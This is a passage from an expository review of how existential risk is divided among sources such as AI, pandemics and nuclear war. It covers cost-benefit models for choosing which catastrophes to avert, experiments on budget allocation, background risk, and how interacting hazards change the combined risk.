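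Gan models rivalry only as a deadline. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing, and allows no AI milestone to arrive more than a year late. One policy devotes all computing power to safety research first, then resumes the original pace of development. If that research is just productive enough for this policy to meet both the deadline and a monthly limit on danger, the remaining catastrophe risk is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But the rival itself is outside the model, so it cannot respond by speeding up, agreeing to pause or making its own dangerous AI.

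### Why an aggregate hazard rate gives no shares

In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI as technological developments that people say have raised existential risk. Their model combines these risks into a single hazard rate. If that rate is 0.1% a year, AI could account for 0.08 percentage points of it or 0.02, and the simulation would still give a 65% chance of survival and a 0.7-point benefit from a ten-year leap.

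To calculate a first-cause share, one would need a separate hazard rate for each source. If source i has the rate δᵢ(t), its share is

∫ S(t) δᵢ(t) dt / [1 − S(∞)],

where S(t) is the probability that humanity has survived every source until time t, and S(∞) is the probability that it survives them all indefinitely. The factor S(t) makes early risks count for more, because fewer possible futures remain by the time later ones arrive. For a removal share, one would also need to know how the other hazard rates would change without source i.

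Jones's models have the opposite gap, since they represent AI explicitly but do not estimate the danger from anything else.

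## Choosing which catastrophes to prevent

Governments cannot pay to prevent every possible catastrophe, so they have to choose. Preventing one catastrophe changes the value of preventing another, and some dangers cost far more to reduce than others. Governments can therefore choose badly if they spend most on the source with the largest share of total risk, or if they carry out every project whose benefit exceeds its cost.

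### Why worthwhile projects compete

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study catastrophes that make people permanently poorer. They measure the benefit of averting one by willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate the threat. The cost is the rate of the permanent consumption tax needed to avert it. On the usual cost-benefit test, society should avert any catastrophe for which willingness to pay exceeds the cost.

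Suppose two catastrophes are certain to strike on the same future date, and each will halve consumption. With moderate risk aversion, people would give up to 40% of their consumption to avert one of them, but only up to 60% to avert both. If averting either one costs 35%, each project is worth doing on its own. But on the paper's welfare scale, where higher is better, society scores −5 if it does nothing, −4.62 if it averts one catastrophe and −4.73 if it averts both, so it should avert only one.

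Paying to avert the first catastrophe makes people poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. It also makes them richer in the future, so the second catastrophe would do less harm. Someone who has given up 40% of consumption for the first project would give up to another 20 points for the second. That is a third of the remaining 60 points, but the second project costs 35% of them, so it is not worth doing. Economists can ignore this effect when they assess a single dam, because a dam barely changes the consumption of a whole country.

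In the full model, consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe cuts it by a random proportion. Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, at its own constant average rate, independently of the other types, and can strike more than once. Utility has the same form as in Jones's models, with risk aversion now written as η and assumed to be above 1. If wᵢ is the willingness to pay to avert catastrophe i and τᵢ is the cost, the benefit and cost in terms of utility are

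Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

Benefits in this form add up across catastrophes, whereas costs multiply, because each tax takes a fraction of what the others leave. Society should avert the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of Bᵢ) / (product of (1 + Kᵢ)).

Adding another catastrophe, j, to a set that society already plans to avert is therefore worthwhile only if

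Bⱼ / Kⱼ > 1 + sum of Bᵢ over that set.

The usual test requires only a benefit-cost ratio above 1. For example, take two catastrophes that society would pay 60% and 20% of consumption to avert, at costs of 20% and 10%. With η at 3, B for the first is 5.25, so the second needs a benefit-cost ratio above 6.25. Its ratio is only 2.39, so society should not avert it, even though people would pay twice the cost to do so if it were the only project available.

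Choosing the best project first and then the next best does not always work either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η at 2. Averting the first costs a third of consumption, and society would pay up to half. Averting either of the others costs a fifth, and society would pay up to three eighths. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, which gives a value of 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the second and third gives 1.41, the highest value of any combination. To be sure of finding the best set, an analyst has to compare every combination, and seven catastrophes have 128.

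Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If society faces many identical threats, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%, it should avert 17 of them when η is 2 and only six when η is 4.

These results depend on how the model represents risk aversion and costs. The usual test would work for each catastrophe separately if η were exactly 1. It would also work if the catastrophes and the cost of preventing them changed the growth rate of consumption instead of its level, although the paper describes this as a less reasonable way to represent the costs.

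### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven threats, using a growth rate and a discount rate of 2% a year.

| Catastrophe | Average number per century | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2 | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only if η = 4 |
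| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only if η = 2 |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only if η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

Every project passes the usual test at both levels of risk aversion. When η is 2, averting all seven catastrophes would cost about 16% of consumption, and society would be willing to pay 34%, so the whole programme passes too. Society would still do better to leave out climate and earthquakes. When η is 4, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe on its own add up to 91% of consumption, but it would give up only 44% to avert them all.

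When η is 2, willingness to pay to avert a climate catastrophe is almost the same as for bioterrorism, but averting the climate catastrophe costs more. When η is 4, willingness to pay is more than twice as high for climate. Bioterrorism is ten times as frequent in the table, but the average climate catastrophe does almost seven times as much damage, and a higher η means greater risk aversion, which gives more weight to severe losses.

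The table also shows that a catastrophe's share of the total is a poor guide to its priority. Storms make up 32% of all the catastrophes that strike, so the first catastrophe has a 32% chance of being a storm, and a less than 1% chance of being a climate catastrophe. Yet with η at 4, society should avert the climate catastrophe and accept the storms.

A policy that works against several threats can change which ones are worth averting. With η at 4, bioterrorism is not worth averting on its own. But if one programme costing 3% of consumption stopped both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, society should pay for it, since stopping nuclear terrorism alone would justify the cost. The model can represent such a programme by treating the two threats as one.

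The model can also represent partial prevention. Halving the rate of a catastrophe yields half the B of eliminating it, but willingness to pay is more than half as large. With η at 4, society would give up 31% of consumption to eliminate the threat from the virus and about 21% to halve it. Projects still compete, because paying for one leaves less consumption to give up for another.

The inputs are weak, and Martin and Pindyck call them speculative. For the annual chance of nuclear terrorism, they average one estimate of 7% with another of 0.5%. They guess the cost of stopping a deadly virus because they knew of no estimates. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes rest on much more data, from 196 countries, but the average damage from these disasters is small. None of the seven catastrophes would end humanity. The list leaves out nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology, and does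 not mention AI, so it cannot show which existential risks deserve the most money.

### Counting deaths as well as lost consumption

A pandemic can kill many people while leaving the survivors about as rich as before. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2021) extended their model to include such deaths and found that society would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics.

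Deaths are hard to include because the model measures all harm as lost consumption. If death is treated as a fall in consumption to zero, utility drops to minus infinity when η is above 1, and society would give up almost everything to avoid even a small chance of death. In a draft of the paper, Martin and Pindyck (2020) instead use the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the choices people make about small risks of dying. It is typically three to ten times a person's lifetime income or consumption.

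They had already used a rough version of this method in their 2015 table. They assumed that the virus would kill 3.5% of people and treated those deaths as equivalent to a 17.5% loss of consumption. If the virus only reduced consumption by 3.5% and killed nobody, the model's formulas would give a willingness to pay of 2.4% with η at 2, instead of 15.9%, and society would do slightly better not to avert it. Averting the virus is worth more than averting any other threat in the table mainly because the virus kills people.

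The later paper also includes the risk of severe economic contractions. This risk and the risk of pandemics each raise willingness to pay to avoid the other, so an analyst who studied either one alone would undervalue preventing it.

The method does not extend easily to extinction, in which everybody dies. Martin and Pindyck justify using the value of a statistical life on the grounds that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They point out that people might pay much more to avoid certain death.

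### Dividing a budget to maximise survival

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) consider catastrophes so bad that avoiding one is of little use if another happens. The aim is then to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. If the risks are independent, that chance is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one.

Each risk i has a baseline survival probability sᵢ and a responsiveness aᵢ, the increase in that probability for each unit of money spent. If the decision-maker spends vᵢ on risk i, the chance of surviving everything is

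(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ).

A small increase in one survival probability has a larger proportional effect when that probability is low. The first unit of money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival to responsiveness, sᵢ/aᵢ. Elga and colleagues call this ratio complacency, because when it is high, people are either likely to survive the risk anyway or unable to do much about it, so there is less reason to focus on it.

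Each unit of money spent on a risk raises its ratio by one. The decision-maker should therefore spend on the risk with the lowest ratio until it equals the next lowest, then spend equally on both until they reach the third, and so on until the money runs out. If k risks receive money, the total budget is T and c̄ is the average of their initial ratios, the best amount for each is

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − sᵢ/aᵢ).

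In the earlier example, people survive the independent sources A and B with probabilities of 70% and 80%. Suppose that spending the whole budget on either source would raise its survival probability by 15 percentage points. The ratios, measured in budgets, are 4.67 for A and 5.33 for B. The best plan gives 83% of the money to A and 17% to B, which brings both survival probabilities to 82.5% and raises the chance of surviving both sources from 56% to 68.1%. An even split would raise it to 67.8%, so using the formula instead gains little in this case.

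The difference can be much larger when survival is unlikely. Suppose people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the overall chance of survival 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% makes it 3.2%. The five-point increase helps more than the 40-point increase because it multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25 instead of 2.

### How people divide the money

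Elga and colleagues tested whether people follow this logic in experiments with 2,072 participants from the United States. In the first experiment, 783 people played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each person solved six problems drawn from a set of 120. Each problem gave the probabilities of three independent disasters and how much spending would reduce each probability. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among the three disasters to minimise the chance that any would happen.

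Participants divided the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which for three risks ranges from 0, when one risk receives everything, to about 1.10, when all three receive the same amount. The average entropy was 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.03 for the participants' allocations.

Participants also allocated too little extra money to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. The researchers fitted a simple model in which people weigh survival and responsiveness (how much money would help) separately instead of using their ratio. Participants gave responsiveness about 80% of the weight that best reproduced the optimal allocations, but gave baseline survival only about 27% of the corresponding weight.

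A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the mistakes. One group of 797 people saw the probability of avoiding each disaster instead of the probability that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each of those probabilities, so they did not have to calculate it. Neither version improved the allocations.

The result for the second group is harder to interpret because the researchers excluded the 59% of its recruits who failed an attention check. About a third failed in the other two groups. This suggests the multiplying factors confused people, so a clearer explanation might still help.

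The participants were also members of the public, not officials who set budgets. In the problems they were given, each extra dollar reduced a risk by the same amount, but in practice the cheapest measures often come first and later ones achieve less. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money more evenly, so real decision-makers with the same habit might make smaller mistakes. Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, so they do not have to compare separate projects.

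### When the risks are small

In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that its example problem gives humanity less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three disasters. He thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. When every risk is small, the total reduction in risk is nearly the sum of the individual reductions, so one can spend the money wherever each dollar removes the most percentage points of risk.

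Elga agreed that the effect is then modest. If people have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the first probability adds 10% more to the overall chance of survival than the same increase in the second. If the first probability is 80%, the advantage is about 24%. In general, the advantage is s₂/s₁ − 1, where s₁ is the lower probability and s₂ the higher. Elga noted that Ord makes the same point about small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

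On Ord's estimates, cutting a technology's risk by one percentage point reduces total risk by a similar amount for most technologies. He puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at 90% for AI, 96.7% for engineered pandemics and 99.9% for nuclear war. A one-point cut in AI risk therefore reduces total risk only 7% more than a one-point cut in pandemic risk, and 11% more than a one-point cut in nuclear risk.

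The choice depends far more on whether a given sum would remove the same number of percentage points from each risk or the same fraction. Halving AI risk would remove five points, while halving nuclear risk would remove 0.05. If the same money could halve either one, spending it on AI would reduce total risk about 111 times as much. If it could remove 0.05 points from either, spending it on AI would reduce total risk only 11% more. Ord's table doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it doesn't cover what spending would achieve.

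### Background risk

Thorstad argues that high background risk lowers the value of reducing any one risk, since people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. His main example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would cut biological extinction risk by 1% of its original level, and that humanity would otherwise survive for another million years with a population of ten billion.

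Thorstad replaces the million years with a future that other catastrophes could cut short. Suppose total existential risk is r per century, biological risk is b, and the spending reduces biological risk only in the current century. The expected gain is then

10¹² × 0.01b / r life-years.

Here 10¹² is the number of life-years in a century with ten billion people, 0.01b is the reduction in risk, and 1/r is the number of centuries humanity could expect to last. Higher background risk raises r, which makes the gain smaller.

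In one version of the original estimate, biological risk is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century, and each life-year saved costs $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates the cost as $7,100 to $20,000 if total risk is 20% per century and the spending lowers biological risk in every century. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000 with total risk at 20% per century, and $1,800 to $5,000 with total risk at 1%. He compares these figures with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities.

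In this model, a higher total risk makes each reduction less valuable, even though people who want more spending on existential risk often stress how high the risk is. The main exception is a future in which risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. Surviving the present danger would then secure a long future, so reducing today's risk could be very valuable even if that risk is high. Thorstad considers this exception doubtful.

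Martin and Pindyck found the opposite. In their model, averting any one catastrophe is worth more when there are others. If the virus were the only threat, their formulas would give a willingness to pay of 12.5% of consumption with η at 2 and 14.5% with η at 4. With the other six threats present, the figures rise to 15.9% and 30.9%.

The two models differ because people survive the other catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's but not in Thorstad's. Survivors are poorer, so further losses hurt them more, whereas extinction leaves less future to save. A single danger, such as nuclear war, could have either effect. It might make the survivors value protection from pandemics more if it left civilisation poor, but would make earlier spending on that protection worth less if it killed everyone.

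Background risk is a stronger argument against spending on existential risk in general than for preferring one source over another. Suppose humanity also faces other dangers that nobody can reduce, and they halve its chance of survival. Spending on AI safety and on pandemic prevention would each achieve half as much, so their ranking would not change. But both would become less valuable relative to malaria prevention, which saves most of its lives soon.

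### From shares to priorities

If sources are independent, and an action reduces one source's risk without affecting the others, the removal share has a simple connection with the benefit:

fall in total risk = total risk × removal share × fraction of that source's risk removed.

Dividing this fall by the cost gives a measure of priority. A source's share is only one of the quantities needed to calculate it.

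On Ord's estimates, if the risks are independent, the removal share is 51% for AI and 16% for engineered pandemics. Suppose $1 billion could remove either 1% of AI risk or 10% of pandemic risk. The AI project would reduce total risk by 0.09 percentage points, and the pandemic project would reduce it by 0.28 points. The money should go to pandemics, although their share is less than a third of AI's. The two projects would be equally good if the pandemic project removed about 3.2 times as large a fraction of its risk as the AI project.

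That break-even figure also depends on how accurate the shares are. It would be about 1 if Ord's estimate for AI were three times too high, and about 12 if the estimate were three times too low.

A first-cause share cannot replace the removal share in this calculation, because eliminating the source that strikes first may only delay a catastrophe. The formula also leaves out any effect the policy has on other sources, for example when an AI safety measure makes pathogens harder to design. The best comparison is between total risk with and without the whole policy, for the same amount of money.

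Analysts have little evidence about how far spending would reduce existential risks, as Gan noted of AI safety research. A government could therefore know that AI accounts for half of total risk and still not know whether its next billion dollars would do more good if spent on reducing AI risk or on preventing pandemics.

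## Catastrophes without a single source

Several disruptions that society could survive separately might together leave it too weak to survive the next shock. It would then be hard to say which source caused the catastrophe, or what share of the total risk each source makes up. A government that divides its budget among AI, pandemics and war assumes instead that each possible catastrophe would come mainly from one of them.

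### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive kind, one abrupt, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She argues that most research assumes the decisive kind, and quotes Ord's description of catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

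Her example of the accumulative kind is a "perfect storm" in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. Five groups of problems have been building up:

- **Manipulation.** Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
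- **Surveillance and loss of trust.** Governments monitor people with AI, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and automated trading can turn small losses into crashes.
- **Loss of rights.** Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling suppress dissent.

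None of these would end civilisation, but each takes away something people would need in an emergency, such as reliable information, trusted institutions or cooperation between countries.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts interrupt essential services and crash the already unstable financial markets, which leads people to riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order together. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks civilisation might then collapse irreversibly.

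She contrasts this with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. That AI takes over computers, factories and energy supplies, and each gain helps it take more. A single system causes the whole catastrophe, so preventing that system would prevent the catastrophe. In the perfect storm, many AI systems each damage a limited part of society. Society sometimes recovers a little, but the damage builds up.

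The usual measures provide little information about the separate disruptions in such a case. Suppose all five occur, and any three would leave society too weak to survive the blackouts. Preventing one would still leave enough to cause the collapse, so each disruption has a removal share of zero, although preventing any three would avert the catastrophe. The Shapley value would give each a fifth, but only because the example treats them as interchangeable. Stopping the cyberattack would help only if no other shock of similar size came later.

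The scenario gives weaker support to the claim that AI as a whole has no meaningful share of the risk. AI contributes to all five disruptions and to the cyberattack, so removing it might prevent the entire sequence. But the catastrophe also requires that political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes block an adequate basic income for people who have lost their jobs, and that international rivalry divide the world economy. With better policies, society might survive the blackouts even if the AI were unchanged.

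### Hazards and the societies they strike

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object more broadly to research that studies one hazard at a time. They call it simplistic to add up the predicted effects of several hazards and ask whether the total would kill everyone, because the harm also depends on how vulnerable a society is, who and what is exposed, and how people respond. Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes, for example, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it disrupted vulnerable infrastructure.

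One approach is to ask how much a given process raises the chance of extinction in a particular state of the world. Under this approach, two researchers could agree about how often volcanoes erupt and still disagree about volcanic risk, because they expect different food reserves or relations between governments.

Cremer and Kemp also reject Ord's distinction between risks and risk factors. Calling a danger "direct" requires an account of how it would kill everyone, and they think this requirement favours speculative dangers. Researchers can give a seemingly complete account for AI because nobody can yet rule out the mechanisms in it, whereas much more data constrains claims about climate change. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on direct risks alone, but showing that climate change deserves a higher place would require an estimate of its indirect effects.

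In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They note that most studies treat threats separately, although global catastrophes tend to combine an initial disaster, a wider collapse that spreads it around the world, and a failure to limit the damage. *Hazards with escalation potential*, by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, identifies two features shared by hazards that could escalate in this way: they can affect several systems at once, and they can bypass a society's established ways of coping.

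In 2022, the US Congress required an assessment of several hazards together over the next 30 years, and RAND researchers carried it out. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examine AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They name four factors that govern how the risks change: technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and interactions among the hazards. The first three can act as common causes, because each can affect several hazards at once.

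Willis and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They found little data on the likelihood or consequences of AI risk and little rigorous modelling of it. Their summary table lists each hazard separately and doesn't estimate the size of any interaction, so readers can't tell from it how much of the pandemic risk depends on AI, or whether adding the pandemic and AI risks would count some catastrophes twice.

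The researchers also list protective measures by hazard. They put stockpiles of food and medical supplies under nuclear war, for example, though survivors of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption would need them too. A government that considered only one hazard at a time would undervalue such stockpiles.

### How interactions change the sum

One event can cause another, two dangers can have a common cause, or one disaster can leave society less able to survive the next. The table below uses invented examples to compare the sum of separate estimates of existential risk with the true total.

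| Structure | Sum of separate estimates | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One event makes another more likely | 1% | 1.5% |
| Common cause, either disaster is enough | 20% | 15% |
| Common cause, only the combination is fatal | 0% | 5% |
| Earlier damage makes the next shock deadlier | 2% | 6.4% |

The top row is a cascade. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that a cyberattack shuts down power grids for months. People would recover from the blackout itself, so a specialist in cyberattacks reports no existential risk. A specialist in war reports a 1% risk, on the assumption that the grids keep working. If a long blackout raises the risk from war to 6%, the total is

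0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%.

The sum of the two reports misses a third of this risk, because neither specialist considered wars that follow a blackout.

In the common-cause examples, there is a 20% chance of severe hostility between great powers. Hostility gives AI and engineered pathogens each an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, and without it neither does. The chance of each disaster is therefore 10%. If either one would be an existential catastrophe, the separate estimates sum to 20%, but the total is

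0.2 × (1 − 0.5²) = 15%.

The sum counts the futures with both disasters twice. Treating the two risks as independent would still give 19%.

The same hostility has the opposite effect if humanity could survive either disaster but not both. Each specialist then reports no existential risk. Someone who assumed the disasters were independent would put the chance of both at 1%, when it is really 5%.

Weakened resilience differs from a cascade because the first shock need not make the second more likely. Suppose two shocks each have a 50% chance of striking, one in each half of the century. A shock has a 2% chance of destroying an intact society but a 20% chance of destroying one that is still damaged. Specialists who assume an intact society put the risk at 1% for each shock. The first estimate is right, but the risk from the second shock is

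0.5 × (0.49 × 20% + 0.50 × 2%) = 5.4%,

where 0.49 is the chance that the first shock strikes and society survives it. The total is 6.4%, more than three times the sum of the separate estimates. Without either one of the shocks, the total would be 1%, so each has a removal share of 84%.

The perfect storm scenario combines all three structures. The cyberattack leads to market crashes, AI is a cause of several of the disruptions, and the loss of trust over years makes the blackouts harder to survive.

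Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that expected losses can be added even when the probabilities of catastrophe cannot. If two disasters each have a 10% chance of killing 100 million people, and neither changes the other's death toll, the expected number of deaths is 20 million however likely they are to coincide. Adding the expected losses gives the wrong total when one disaster changes the damage from the other. If an extra 200 million people die when both strike, expected deaths are 22 million if the disasters are independent, and 30 million if a common cause raises the chance of both to 5%.

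An analyst might correctly add up the expected deaths from each disaster and still underestimate existential risk. If only the combination of two disasters could end civilisation, the risk depends on how often they coincide, which cannot be calculated from the expected deaths alone.

### Replies to the argument

Interaction can also reduce risk. In the two-shock example, if people respond to the first shock by preparing better, and this halves the second shock's danger to 1%, the total is 1.7% instead of about 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that responses can dampen a disruption, and backup systems or alternative suppliers can stop it from spreading. One disaster might also remove another danger, as when a long blackout shuts down the data centres that a dangerous AI needs.

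Kasirzadeh also has to explain why the damage would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more interconnected. Her example is Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent. Her scenario ends with widespread war and failing infrastructure, and she does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

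Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions with the formula

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose a perfect storm, a disaster on the scale of civilisation, has a 20% chance of happening. If humanity would then have a 99% chance of avoiding permanent loss, the storm contributes 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. If that chance is 90%, it contributes two points. A society that had not recovered after a century might still recover later, so a claim of permanent loss must explain why no realistic way back remains.

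The last term in the formula covers permanent losses without a large disaster. People might gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose the knowledge and organisations they would need to take those decisions back. This could be a more convincing example of accumulation than the perfect storm, because the same process that reduces people's control also removes their means of recovering it. People could still avoid this by keeping their skills and maintaining alternatives to the AI.

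Separate estimates may already include indirect effects. Ord's total includes catastrophes to which great-power war contributes, and biosecurity experts' forecasts of human-caused epidemics account for some help from AI. In the blackout example, a specialist who considered every route to war would report 1.5%, which would need no correction. If the specialist in cyberattacks also counted the 0.6% chance that a blackout leads to an existential war, the sum would rise to 2.1%, which is too high.

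Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can forecast how small changes will affect a complex society over the long run. That doubt is equally a reason to distrust low and high estimates of indirect risks. Kasirzadeh claims only that accumulative catastrophe is not inherently less plausible than the decisive kind. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise do not claim that compound disasters are more likely than other routes.

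### What evidence could measure an interaction

Beard and colleagues compare two methods of modelling how a system fails. A fault tree starts with the failure and works backwards through its causes, which it joins with "and" or "or". A Bayesian network gives each event a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the events that directly affect it. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks for systems whose parts depend on one another or can fail from a common cause.

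In the blackout example, the table for war has two entries, 1% with working grids and 6% without. A collapse that depends on five disruptions would need 32 entries, one for each combination of disruptions. As of 2020, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is sparse, the results can depend heavily on the modeller's initial assumptions. Even a simple model can leave great uncertainty. Two groups used the same one to estimate the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

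To estimate the risk of a cascade, researchers could compare how often the second event follows the first with how often it happens otherwise. Records of blackouts, financial crises and local conflicts might help. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that correlation alone does not show that one failure caused another. A hostile government might attack a power grid and also start a war, without the blackout causing the war. Better evidence would come from similar attacks that cut power in some places but not others, for example because some happened to have backup power. If conflict was less common where the power stayed on, the blackouts probably contributed to it.

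To account for a common cause, researchers would need to know how much each danger changes when the cause changes. They could study whether hostility between countries leads to both more weapons research and weaker precautions with AI, and whether the two tend to coincide.

Weakened resilience may be easier to study, because many places suffer repeated disasters. Researchers could compare the damage from similar storms or epidemics in places that had recently suffered another disaster and places that had not. They would also need to measure how quickly places recover. In the two-shock example, a 50% chance of full recovery before the second shock would lower the total risk from 6.4% to 4.2%.

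Near misses can provide evidence about events too rare to appear in the record. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century. A century without an impact is therefore only weak evidence of safety, but asteroids that passed close by would reveal some of the danger. In the same way, researchers could look for crises that almost caused another crisis, such as a communications failure that almost led to a military attack.

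Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. She also recommends computer simulations of how disruptions build up, but acknowledges that researchers still lack good methods for calculating the combined risk.

Data from smaller disasters would still leave much unknown about global ones. A damaged region usually receives food, money and engineers from elsewhere, but if the same disaster struck every region at once, none could get outside help. Backup systems that worked separately in local emergencies might also fail together in a global one if they all relied on the same communications network.
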